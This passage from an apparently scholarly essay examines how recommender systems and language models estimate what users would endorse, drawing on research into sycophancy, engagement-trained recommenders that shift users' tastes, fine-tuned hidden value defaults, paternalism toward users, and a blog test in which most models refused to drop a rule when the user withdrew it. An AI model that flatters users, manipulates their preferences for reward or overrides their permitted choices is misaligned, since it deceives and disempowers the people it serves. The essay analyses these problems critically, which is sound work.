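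The software chooses which observations to group together, which gives it a good deal of influence over how a user appears. In an example from the paper, someone juggles many administrative tasks. This suggests that she overcommits if it is grouped with her volunteering for extra work in her lab, but "productive procrastination" if it is grouped with her unfinished high-priority tasks. She would need help saying no in the first case and help getting started in the second.

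A model's own judgement also enters when it interprets the user's words. If Dina asks her library app for "well-written" novels, she may mean novels with dialogue that makes her laugh on the train. A model trained on literary criticism may think she means prize winners, and recommend the kind of books she has been failing to enjoy. It would be following her instruction by its own standard, and the record wouldn't show whose standard it had used.

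### Answers that come with the question

Asking the user may not solve these problems, because the wording of a question can shape the answer, as with the two messages about Carmen's viewing time. She has not already formed a view, so she is especially likely to accept whatever the question suggests.

The model may then wrongly treat its own suggestion as Carmen's testimony. Suppose it asks her, "Do your evenings sometimes get away from you?" Suppose also that 80% of people who would disown a habit like hers say yes, as do 60% of those who would endorse it, because almost everyone's evenings get away from them sometimes. If the model had put the probability that she would disown the habit at 50%, her yes, with a likelihood ratio of only 4 to 3, should raise it to 57%.

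But the profile may record only that Carmen "feels her evenings get away from her". When the model reads this a week later, it looks like something she volunteered. An unprompted complaint might count as 8-to-1 evidence, which would raise the probability to 89%. Carmen did say yes, but the profile omits that she was answering the model's question. Storing the question with the answer would prevent this error, though it wouldn't undo any change that the question made in Carmen.

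### Defaults that come from training

Developers train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and some also train them on written principles. Either way, the model acquires tendencies that apply to every user, including users who don't share them.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured one such tendency. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios without saying how much risk was acceptable. They then described each model's choices with a formula:

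$$
V = \mu - \beta\,(\sigma^2+\mu^2)
$$

Here *μ* is a portfolio's expected return in per cent, *σ* is the standard deviation of that return, which measures how widely it varies, and *β* is the model's aversion to risk. Every model was risk-averse, with a positive *β*, but the highest estimate, about 0.011, was nearly four times the lowest.

Suppose a customer is choosing between a portfolio that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 15% and one that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. GPT-4o's estimated *β* of 0.007 gives them values of 5.98 and 4.69, so it should prefer the safer portfolio. GPT-4o mini's estimated *β* of 0.004 gives values of 6.84 and 7.82, so it should prefer the riskier one. If the customer didn't say how much risk to take, these two models from the same company would give opposite advice.

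These attitudes were fairly systematic, but presentation affected them. When both portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position on the list. Adding a plainly worse third portfolio changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. The task also matters, since GPT-5 showed no risk aversion when Kim and colleagues asked it to recommend allocations to an unknown customer. A model's "own preference" may therefore be less like a person's settled taste than the phrase suggests.

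These results don't show that the companies chose those levels of risk aversion, but Buchanan and Foster showed that a company could. They fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models (trained it further on examples), first towards near indifference to risk and then towards a stronger aversion, and its choices closely matched both targets. The same method may work for views about how people should spend their evenings, and users couldn't easily tell that someone had set those views.

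A platform might try to override such defaults by telling the model to adopt the user's values. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested how long the effect of such an instruction lasts. They used two pairs of competing but respectable values: self-direction against security, and *universalism* (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. Three assistant models held ten-turn conversations with another language model that played the user. The researchers used patterns in the assistant's internal activity to estimate which value it was expressing.

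Without steering, all three assistants leaned towards self-direction and universalism. The researchers then steered each assistant towards one value, through written instructions or by altering its internal activity, while the simulated user pushed for the opposite one. In 39 of 48 such cases, the value the assistant already favoured prevailed. It made little difference whether the assistant or the user was arguing for that value.

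Some of the steering also wore off. In one set of conversations, both the instructions and the simulated user favoured power over universalism. One of the Llama models moved towards power for three or four turns but had drifted back to universalism by the seventh. Its answers remained fluent, so a reader might not have noticed the change. Someone who tested the model only at the start would have concluded that the instruction worked.

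The users in this experiment were simulated, the assistants were fairly small open-weight models, and the measure of values was only moderately accurate. Results about a value like universalism also may not carry over to a taste for celebrity gossip. But a recommender that interviews Boris, updates his profile and scores his clips every night is having a very long conversation with him. If the instruction "respect this user's taste for light entertainment" loses its effect over that conversation, a test in the first week won't reveal it.

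### How human stand-ins do

People face the same task when a patient is too ill to decide about treatment. Under the *substituted-judgement* standard, which American courts have applied to medical treatment since the 1970s, a surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, even if the surrogate would choose differently. If nobody can tell what that is, the surrogate usually goes by the patient's best interests. The standard's name is misleading here, because it forbids surrogates from replacing the patient's judgement with their own, which is the risk with recommenders.

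Surrogates try to meet the standard but often fail. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed sixteen studies that asked patients what they would want in hypothetical situations and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed the matter with them beforehand.

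Some of the errors come from projection. In 2001 Angela Fagerlin and colleagues asked surrogates what a close relative or other patient would want, and what they would want for themselves. The surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patient's. Projection isn't always a mistake, because relatives often want similar things, and a daughter's wishes are some evidence of her father's. A language model's leanings aren't evidence about Boris in that way, and they are the same for everyone it serves. A model that underrates gossip will do so in every profile, whereas if Boris's sister misjudges him, only his feed is wrong, and other people's sisters will err in other directions.

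The standard doesn't work for people who never formed a view. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts applied it to Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia whose profound intellectual disability had always prevented him from making medical decisions. The court approved withholding chemotherapy as the decision he would have made. Critics replied that there was no such decision to discover, and that the judges had weighed his interests and attributed the result to him. Carmen can at least answer questions, but until somebody asks her, a profile of what she "would endorse" has the same defect as that ruling. The platform would be more honest if it said it was acting on its own view of what is good for her.

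People project their ideals, as well as their tastes, onto others. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), the economists Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels let some participants decide which payments others could choose from, such as a smaller sum soon or a larger one later. These participants often removed the impatient options, although they could have offered advice, and they believed they were helping.

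The participants acted as if they wanted to hold other people to their own aspirations. They didn't seem to be protecting others from temptations they knew from experience, because they didn't tend to remove the options they wished they could resist themselves. This is the closest human counterpart to a model that cuts gossip from Boris's feed. The model could do this without any weakness for gossip, as long as it had an ideal of a well-spent evening and control over the options.

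### Agreeing with whatever the user said last

A developer worried about this might train the model to go along with the user, but that leads to the opposite failure, called *sycophancy*. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in all five AI assistants they tested. They traced it partly to training on human ratings, because people tend to prefer answers that match their views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The assistants in Liscio and colleagues' experiment showed a milder form of sycophancy, generally moving towards a value when only the simulated user was pushing for it.

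Flattery is a problem for a recommender because people don't always stand by their latest wish. Suppose Ana has said on several calm mornings that she wants to stop watching gossip, and the model puts the chance that she endorses watching it at 5%. At 11:40 p.m. she types, "Honestly, I love this stuff, give me more." Her message is weak evidence about what she endorses, because it reports how she feels at bedtime. If the model counts it as 2 to 1 evidence that she endorses watching gossip, the chance rises to about 10%. A flattering model might count it as 50 to 1, which would raise the chance to 72%.

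This defers to only one of Ana's desires, the one she is expressing as she types. Recommenders that learn from clicks have always done much the same. Making a model more agreeable therefore doesn't make it less likely to replace Ana's judgement in general. It could agree with everything she says in conversation and still apply its own defaults when it scores her clips.

The model can also avoid flattery without refusing a user's request. If she asks for gossip tonight, it can show her gossip, but it shouldn't change its record of what she endorses because of one late-night message.

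### An opinion with a label on it

Building a language model that has no view of gossip would be hard, and might not be desirable. Ana's sister has opinions about how Ana spends her evenings. When she says, "I think you'd feel better if you went to bed," she gives Ana an opinion to consider but doesn't replace Ana's judgement, because Ana then does as she likes.

A recommender can make the same separation by storing its estimate of what the user endorses separately from its own opinion, and letting only the estimate affect the ranking. It can give its opinion in a message. For example, it might tell Carmen, "I suspect these clips are keeping you up, though you've never said that you mind. Would you like fewer of them?" This tells her whose opinion it is, what it is based on and what evidence is missing. If she says no, the clips keep their ranking, and she doesn't have to defend her answer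 or repeat it every week.

A model starts to substitute its judgement for the user's when it includes its own opinion, unlabelled, in its estimate of what they would endorse. For example, it might suspect that gossip clips are bad for Carmen, conclude that she would disown them on reflection, and remove them on her behalf. The suspicion might be as well founded as one the model stated openly, but Carmen never gets to disagree with it, because the feed presents it to her as her own view.

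Brown wants recommendations to come with reasons, which supports this arrangement. Brown compares "You should take the job" with "You should take it, because you'd make a great manager." The reason lets the other person check whether the advice fits. Boris might read that the clips are keeping him up, remember that he sleeps well, and ignore the suggestion.

Under this arrangement, the system needs to keep accurate records as well as speak honestly. If Carmen replies, "You're probably right," the profile should record that she said so after hearing the model's opinion. Her agreement may be sincere and lasting, but it is weaker evidence of what she would have concluded by herself than if she had expressed the same view before the model gave its own.

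## What if the recommender shapes the reflection it is supposed to follow?

A careful profile can separate what Carmen said before the model gave its opinion from what she said afterwards. The feed's influence is harder to isolate because it affects her every night. Suppose a recommender predicts that Carmen would endorse a feed of short comedy clips, and shows her more of them. A month later she has favourite performers and a running joke with a colleague who watches the same clips. She sincerely tells a survey that she is glad of the feed. The prediction has come true, but perhaps only because the recommender acted on it.

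### Two feeds that both pass

A hypothetical platform has 1,000 users and two feeds, one of comedy clips and one of long documentaries. Before seeing either, half the users say on reflection that they would endorse the comedy feed, and half choose the documentaries. The platform then assigns the feeds at random. After a month, 80% of the users assigned to each feed endorse it.

| Group | Endorse comedy, before | Endorse comedy, after | Endorse documentaries, before | Endorse documentaries, after |
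|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people on the comedy feed | 250 | 400 | 250 | 100 |
| 500 people on the documentary feed | 250 | 100 | 250 | 400 |

The comedy team surveys its users and reports that its model predicts endorsement with 80% accuracy. The documentary team can report the same. But a model that made the same prediction for everyone, without using any data about them, would also have been 80% accurate. It would have been right half the time if tested against the answers people gave before the month began. At least 150 people in each group changed their minds, and the teams count all of them as successful predictions.

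A recommender can change what people like without deceiving anyone. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that people tend to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment, people's ratings of a product's proportions rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale each time they saw it again. Curmei and colleagues model this by moving a person's taste a fixed fraction of the way towards each item they see. If the fraction is 5% and Carmen watches one similar clip a night, her taste moves 79% of the way towards those clips in 30 nights.

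Repetition can also put people off. In another experiment they describe, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute. These experiments measured liking, and people can come to like something without endorsing the desire for it. So the 80% is only an illustration, and a real feed might change far fewer minds. Carmen is probably among the easier people to change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that making choices alters preferences most when they are weak or uncertain to begin with.

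Systems that ask users to reflect can produce the same loop. Barua and colleagues illustrate Compass, their YouTube extension, with an imagined user who wants more scientific fun facts. Compass asks her about a clip on human culture and widens the topic when she says yes. A later summary shows that many of the clips it has found are about the humanities. She realises that she enjoys history and adds that too. Her saved preferences would look the same whether she had discovered an existing interest or acquired one because the extension kept finding such clips.

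### When changing people pays

Some recommenders could learn to change users' tastes because training rewards it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content exists for them. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over many steps can therefore score higher by moving users towards those tastes, even if no engineer intended it.

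They demonstrated this with simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever seemed likely to be rewarding, given what the feed offered. A recommender that planned ahead pushed the users' tastes away from where they started and towards one another. Carroll and colleagues then scored the items the users had picked in three ways: by the tastes they had at the time, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

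| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that plans ahead without a penalty scores best in the first column and worst in the other two. The first column corresponds to an ordinary engagement figure, so a platform that tracked only engagement would choose the recommender that had changed its users the most. The third recommender gave up some engagement and scored much better in the other two columns, which its training rewarded.

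Carroll and colleagues call the preference shifts under random recommendations "natural". Ideally they would compare users with someone who could see everything on offer and choose freely, but nobody can collect data on such a person. Random recommendations are a doubtful substitute, because if nine-tenths of a catalogue is comedy, a random feed will familiarise people with comedy.

The simulation shows only that the problem is possible. The researchers chose a setting where a recommender would benefit from shifting users' tastes, and they acknowledge that real systems may not be like that. Their measure of taste covers what a user currently enjoys, so it would leave out Ana's wish to enjoy something else.

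### Which self should judge?

The three columns are three answers to a more general question, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out formally. They treat a person's state of mind, θ, as one of the things a system's actions can change. The total value of what the system does over *H* steps is then:

$$
\text{value} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})
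$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the system's action, and *R* is how much a person in state of mind θ values the result. The difficulty is choosing which θ to use.

In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores -100 by his current values, but it also turns him into a believer, who values each later one at +100. If each post is scored by Bob's values at the time he is shown it, the total is zero after two posts and +100 after three. A system that maximizes this total and plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. The original Bob would object and the converted Bob would approve, and no course of action is best for both.

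Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing, and find a fault in each.

| Option | Whose values count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence counts as good if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock people into old preferences |
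| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | The system is less capable, and some harmful influence pays off at once |
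| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing passes |

Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it doesn't work in general. Clickbait gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will always choose it, while one that plans further may avoid it.

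For the two feeds, judging by the **earlier self** seems safest, because everyone gets the feed they chose beforehand and the platform gains nothing by converting them. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the platform first asks, this rule keeps showing them to him and pulls him back if he begins to doubt. It can also hold people to ambitions they would regret fulfilling. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original values would make him a poet and keep him one. For Carmen, the earlier answer may have been little more than a guess about a feed she had never seen.

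The **later self** at least knows what the feed is like. Someone who has watched 30 documentaries is in a better position to judge them, and may have good reason to reject their earlier opinion. But the month of watching also changed them, and both feeds pass the test of the later self's approval. Kanwal and Tran's framework has this problem because it defines reflective endorsement by how a person evaluates what happened from their final state. They also want to limit manipulation and conflict between a person's wants and values, and the framework would need those limits to distinguish the comedy feed from the documentary feed.

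Requiring both selves to approve would exclude the 150 or more converts in each group. The strictest version of this requirement is Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD, short for "Pareto-unambiguous desirability". Every version of the person that the system could bring about must find it at least as good as no system. A system that gives a comedy fan comedy, and leaves her happy with it, might still fail this test, because the documentary fan she could have become might prefer no feed to a comedy feed. Kanwal and Tran object that following the rule would often mean doing nothing, although systems that people use can't avoid influencing them.

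The mathematics can't settle the choice either. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. If Bob dreaded physiotherapy but valued it once he had begun, changing his preferences might seem kind.

### Asking people how they want to change

Perhaps the person should decide which changes to their preferences are welcome. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a recommender can't distinguish welcome shifts from manipulative ones by analysing causes alone. ("Meta-preferences" is their term for second-order preferences.) Some people are glad that a feed has changed their tastes, and penalising every unnatural shift would deprive them of such changes.

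They also distinguish disliking a taste one has from wanting different tastes in future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. People also have *preference-change preferences*, which are preferences about how their tastes change. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste for documentaries by watching good ones, but not by having an app remove everything else.

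This could settle the two-feed case for some users. Suppose a comedy fan says beforehand, "I'd like to become someone who watches documentaries, and you can help by showing me some". If she later endorses her new tastes, she is endorsing a change she asked for. Another comedy fan who ends up equally pleased with documentaries, but had asked the app to leave her tastes alone, has grounds for complaint even if she no longer wants to complain. A user's earlier instructions then apply to the change in her tastes, so they don't have to fix those tastes for ever.

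Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about content in advance. But a film board can see whether a film is violent, while the recommender would have to forecast how a hundred clips would change Carmen's preferences.

The same circularity can arise with meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could first change people's meta-preferences and then change their tastes with permission. A feed of self-improvement videos might persuade Carmen that she wants an app to improve her. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could alter them.

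Even an informed user may have no preference that decides the matter. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the "as judged by themselves" test, which Sunstein had applied to nudges, gives no unique answer for some life-changing experiences, because people might be happy either way. They suggest that a standard of welfare could sometimes decide. A month of documentaries is a much smaller change, but it raises the same problem, and a recommender that used a welfare standard would need to specify whose it was.

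### Wanting what the feed has

A person's tastes can also adapt to what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If satisfying preferences is all that matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm. Elster calls the fox's change in preference *adaptive preference formation*, and argues that such preferences can't justify the restriction that caused them. He distinguishes it from *character planning*, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have.

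Some of the comedy group may have stopped wanting documentaries because the platform never showed them any. Their contentment would then be poor evidence that the platform was right to leave documentaries out. It would be better evidence if they had decided that their evenings were too short for documentaries and had set out to enjoy something lighter.

Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences of this kind are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes these from the others. This answer is attractive for someone who has learned to love the town they couldn't afford to leave. It helps less with the two feeds, because the feed may have changed the person's appraisal too. Christman's test is whether people would feel alienated from a desire if they reflected on how it arose, which at least directs their attention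 to the missing documentaries. But they can't consider that history unless the platform tells them what it left out.

### Comparing chatbots with citizens' assemblies

Another approach is to judge a change by whether the process behind it was good, without specifying which direction the change should take. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) did this for political opinions in *DeliberationBench*, using deliberative polls as their standard. In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. The organisers then survey the same people again.

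Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each to one of six language models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed a group of proposals with the model, for ten minutes on average. The others talked to it about travel.

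About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On a 0-to-10 scale, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots, counting moves in either direction. Proposals that gained more support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain more after the conversations. This association was statistically significant for both sets of questions, and the researchers found no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The models had similar effects on opinion, although participants enjoyed some much more than others.

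The conversations didn't reduce polarisation as the deliberative polls had. The polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, whereas the conversations left it almost unchanged (0.03 points wider). The overall spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose after the conversations, though the rise wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given people the answers they wanted to hear, but didn't test this.

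Average shifts can match even when individuals change in different ways. If two people start at 4 and 6 and a deliberative poll brings both to 5.5, the average rises by half a point. If a chatbot leaves the first at 4 and moves the second to 7, the average rises by the same amount, but the gap between them grows from 2 points to 3. Even if every individual moved identically, one person might have changed their mind because of a good argument and another because of flattery. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar shifts don't show that the mechanisms are similar, and they don't propose the benchmark as a training target. They regard a match as initial evidence of acceptable influence, which seems reasonable for policy questions.

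Deliberation by a representative sample would be much weaker evidence about what people want to watch than about what they want done on carbon emissions. Citizens who discuss emissions are considering a shared decision, with common facts and effects on other people, so hearing from those who disagree is part of deliberating well. What Carmen watches in the evening is mostly her own business. If a sample deliberated about celebrity gossip and 70% rejected it, that wouldn't make Boris's endorsement of it a mistake.

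Deliberative polls don't provide a neutral target. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that the "considered judgment" from such a poll is hypothetical, since it represents what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider the issue. Participants also choose among options that the organisers set in advance. In a similar exercise for recommenders, someone would have to select the feeds, and a ten-minute conversation would reveal little about how watching something every night for a year affects a person.

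### Hao, Farah and the wrong explanation

An influence can help people understand themselves without giving them any arguments. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his mid-forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. His attraction to men has come to play little part in his life. Then he notices that much of his feed is aimed at LGBTQ+ people, concludes that his own behaviour must resemble theirs, and begins to want to explore that side of himself.

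Under a rule that protected Hao's earlier preferences, the recommender would have to prevent this shift. Brown sees the shift as a gain in self-understanding, and the case supports him to the extent that the feed reminded Hao of something true and let Hao decide. The new desire came from Hao's reflection, even though he might never have had it without the recommendations.

Yet Hao may be wrong about why he saw those posts. Brown adds that he might live in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with a large LGBTQ+ population, and that the recommender might have been responding to his address. This mistake would not mislead Hao about himself, because he already knew he was bisexual. Farah, the progressive Muslim whose feed misled her about how she behaves, has no such independent knowledge. She might be happier after distancing herself from her family, and endorse the change, but she would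 have made it for a false reason.

An explanation might have spared Farah this, although Brown acknowledges that engineers can't yet explain the most complex recommenders well. For the two feeds, it would also need to include how the recommender helped produce the behaviour. "You're seeing comedy because you often watch comedy" would be accurate for Carmen after her month, but it would encourage her to think the app was responding to a habit she already had. "You often watch comedy, which is nearly all we've shown you since May" would give her a reason to wonder what else she might have liked.

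## When may a system hold people to what they endorsed earlier?

Last Sunday Ana typed "no more gossip clips" into her video app, and the app stopped showing them. On Thursday night she types, "Show me some gossip." Even if the app correctly infers that she still wishes she weren't drawn to the clips and would say so tomorrow, that alone doesn't justify refusing her request. Similarly, knowing that a friend wants to quit smoking doesn't by itself entitle someone to take the cigarette out of the friend's hand.

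Some people would say the app should do what Ana asks tonight. Others would say it should still follow her instruction from Sunday, at least if she gave it with nights like this in mind. A bolder view is that the app may step in for her own good, whatever she said on Sunday.

### The case for tonight's request

By Thursday, Ana knows things she didn't know on Sunday. She may have had a horrible day and decided that one evening of gossip is fine. What she endorsed on Sunday has no higher authority than that decision, and she doesn't have to revoke it before choosing differently, because she never gave up the right to decide how to spend her evenings.

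The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. If the app complies and Ana was lapsing, she loses an hour and can complain in the morning. If it refuses and she had changed her mind, a company has overruled an adult on a matter that affects almost nobody else, and she has no one to appeal to at midnight.

Ana may also have a second-order preference not to be managed. She wishes she wanted gossip less, but she wants to work on that herself, even if she fails. She might let her sister hide her phone and be furious if an app did the equivalent. A formula that adds a term for endorsement doesn't capture this preference, because the probability that Ana disowns her taste is not the probability that she wants the platform to act on her disapproval. She would be asking for help if she set a time limit, but not if she only grumbled to a friend.

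The weak point of this view is that the app influences when and how people ask. If it sends a notification about a celebrity wedding at 11:35, it has partly caused Ana's request at 11:40. A rule of always following the latest request would reward whichever company is best at prompting people when they are tired.

### What Ulysses did

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He begs, and they tighten the ropes. Gerald Dworkin, whose account of autonomy required independent reflection, writes in *Paternalism* (1972) that the crew are entitled to ignore Ulysses even if he claims to have changed his mind, because that is the change he wanted to guard against.

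The case of Ulysses is convincing because of how he gave the order. The plan was his own, and he foresaw that he would ask to be released, told the crew how to respond, and chose a restraint that would end once the ship had passed the Sirens.

"No more gossip clips" has hardly any of these features. Ana may only have meant that the app should stop offering the clips unasked, leaving her free to ask for them. To bind herself as Ulysses did, she would have to write something like "If I ask for gossip after ten on a weeknight before the end of March, say no." The app could then refuse her on Thursday on the reasonable ground that she had asked it to.

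Some people with bipolar disorder make similar arrangements, which psychiatrists call Ulysses contracts. While well, they ask their doctors to treat them during a future manic episode even if they object at the time. The doctors can look for the symptoms the patient described. An app has little evidence beyond the time of night that Ana isn't thinking as she normally would, and that evidence is weak because many people make good decisions at 11:40.

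A person's earlier judgement isn't always wiser than their later one. After a colleague laughs at her book, Dina might tell her library app to keep her away from romance novels for a year and ignore any protests. She would be calmer when she protested than when she gave the instruction. Because a commitment should carry only as much weight as the reflection behind it, the app could wait a day and ask Dina to confirm hers before it took effect.

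It would also need to let the user withdraw the commitment. In *The lighthouse*, an informal test, the pseudonymous blogger EshAlora (2026) told nineteen language models to end every reply with a fixed line and to make no exception, even if the user later asked for one. In the 28th message of a long story, the user stepped out of the game, said the test was over and asked to drop the rule. Thirteen of the nineteen refused. One scene about a meaningless line is weak evidence, but it suggests that many current models would hold Ana to a promise if she worded it strictly enough. It is harder to say whether they should, because the wording that protects her from a lapse would also bind her after she had really changed her mind.

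### Soft and hard paternalism

Dworkin's 1972 article defines paternalism roughly as interfering with people's liberty for reasons that concern only their own welfare, interests or values. If Ana signed up for the refusal, it is doubtful that the app is being paternalistic. It clearly would be if it refused Boris, who never asked it to.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), separates two kinds of paternalism. *Soft paternalism* allows interference only when a person's choice is substantially involuntary, for instance because they are misinformed or not in control of themselves, or when a brief intervention is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. *Hard paternalism* allows interference even when the choice is fully voluntary. The usual example comes from John Stuart Mill, who held that an officer may seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no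 time to warn them, since that person doesn't want to fall into the river. Once the person knows about the danger, a soft paternalist lets them cross, while a hard paternalist may still hold them back.

Whether paternalism is soft or hard depends on the reason for intervening, although many people use "soft" to mean gentle methods. Mill's officer grabs a stranger by the coat and is still a soft paternalist. Suppose Boris has thought about gossip, and an app with that information quietly moves it down his feed on the grounds that he deserves better. This is hard paternalism, even though the method is very gentle.

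Feinberg doubted that soft paternalism was really paternalism, because it protects people from choices that aren't truly theirs. He judged whether a choice was truly someone's own by their knowledge, the pressure on them and their capacity. Ana knows what a gossip clip is, nobody is forcing her to watch, and she is tired but still capable of deciding. Feinberg also demanded more voluntariness for choices that risked graver or less reversible harm, and an hour of clips risks very little. Her request tonight can therefore be voluntary enough for Feinberg even though she disowns the desire behind it, which Frankfurt would call external to her. A designer who has read Frankfurt may be tempted to treat every disowned desire as involuntary, but that would let the designer override almost any bad habit and call it soft paternalism.

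Hard paternalism has a serious defence as well. Dworkin argues that people who know they are prone to weakness and error would sensibly agree in advance to some limits on their own choices, as insurance. The philosopher Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013), arguing that people reason badly in predictable ways that often defeat their own aims, and that coercion is justified when it helps them achieve those aims and its drawbacks are acceptable. A defender could add that the platform helped to form Ana's habit and already chooses what she sees in her feed, so it can't claim to be leaving her alone.

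The defence best suits dangers like smoking, where nearly everyone shares the aim and the harm is large and well measured. It works badly for gossip, since people like Boris don't share the aim. Dworkin himself places the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere, and requires them to use the least restrictive means that would work. A platform could hardly meet that burden for gossip clips, and it has less restrictive options.

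### Asking instead of refusing

Feinberg's allowance for a brief intervention is a good reason to add *friction*, a small obstacle between a request and its result. The app might ask, "You took gossip off your feed on Sunday. Is tonight an exception?" Ana can tap yes to get her clips, but the question might remind her that she meant to go to bed.

An invented example shows when this is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that Ana's request is considered rather than a lapse. Suppose that giving in to a lapse costs her 3 and that refusing a considered request costs her 4. The question costs 0.5 in annoyance, makes her drop the idea in 60% of lapses, and never deters her when she means it. The expected costs are then:

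$$
\text{comply} = 3(1-p) \qquad \text{refuse} = 4p \qquad \text{ask} = 0.5 + 0.4\times 3(1-p)
$$

| Chance that the request is considered | Comply | Refuse | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.70 | 0.40 | 1.58 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 3.60 | 0.62 |

Asking is best when *p* is between about 33% and 72%, and *p* will often fall in that range when an app can't tell a lapse from a change of mind. If Ana hates being asked, so that the question carries a penalty of 2 instead of 0.5, complying is better than asking at all three levels in the table. Her preference not to be managed can count against even a polite question, especially one the app has asked many times.

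The top row is troubling because the calculation favours refusal there. Someone who thinks the decision belongs to Ana would object that the calculation treats her right to decide as a penalty of 4, which is outweighed whenever the model is confident enough. The 10% is also the model's own estimate, so a model biased against gossip would often favour refusal. A platform could use the calculation to choose between complying and asking, and refuse only people who have instructed it to.

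Delay is a stronger form of friction. In the screen-time experiment with American adults, the limits people set took effect the next day. An app could similarly delay a request to lift a removal until the next morning. But for someone who wants gossip tonight, that delay amounts to a refusal. It would be fairer to let Ana choose the delay on Sunday, anywhere from none to a day.

Defaults mostly affect people who never ask for a change. An app could stop playing the next gossip clip automatically after eleven at night, while leaving the clips easy to find. Boris would need one extra tap to keep watching. Carmen might go to bed earlier, and perhaps be glad of it, but the "as judged by themselves" standard can't justify the change for someone who would be content either way. Leaving autoplay on is also a default, so the platform can't avoid the decision, but it can tell her about the setting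 and let her reverse it in one step.

Removing clips from the feed lacks these advantages, because Carmen sees nothing she could reverse and has no reason to suspect that anyone made a decision.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Companies that train language models have had to write rules about much the same conflict. Anthropic's are in a long document that it uses in training its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, ask the model to attend to several things when someone makes a request. These include the person's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", the deeper goals behind them, the right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", and their long-term flourishing. (Carlsmith is the philosopher whose doubts about idealised values came up earlier.)

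For Ana these considerations conflict. Her immediate desire is for clips, but her deeper goal is presumably to stop wanting them. The constitution's example of respecting autonomy is a programmer who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix the bug the programmer's way. By analogy, a Claude-based recommender could mention what Ana said on Sunday and then show her the clips. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to care about a user's wellbeing "without being paternalistic", which seems to rule out flatly refusing to show them.

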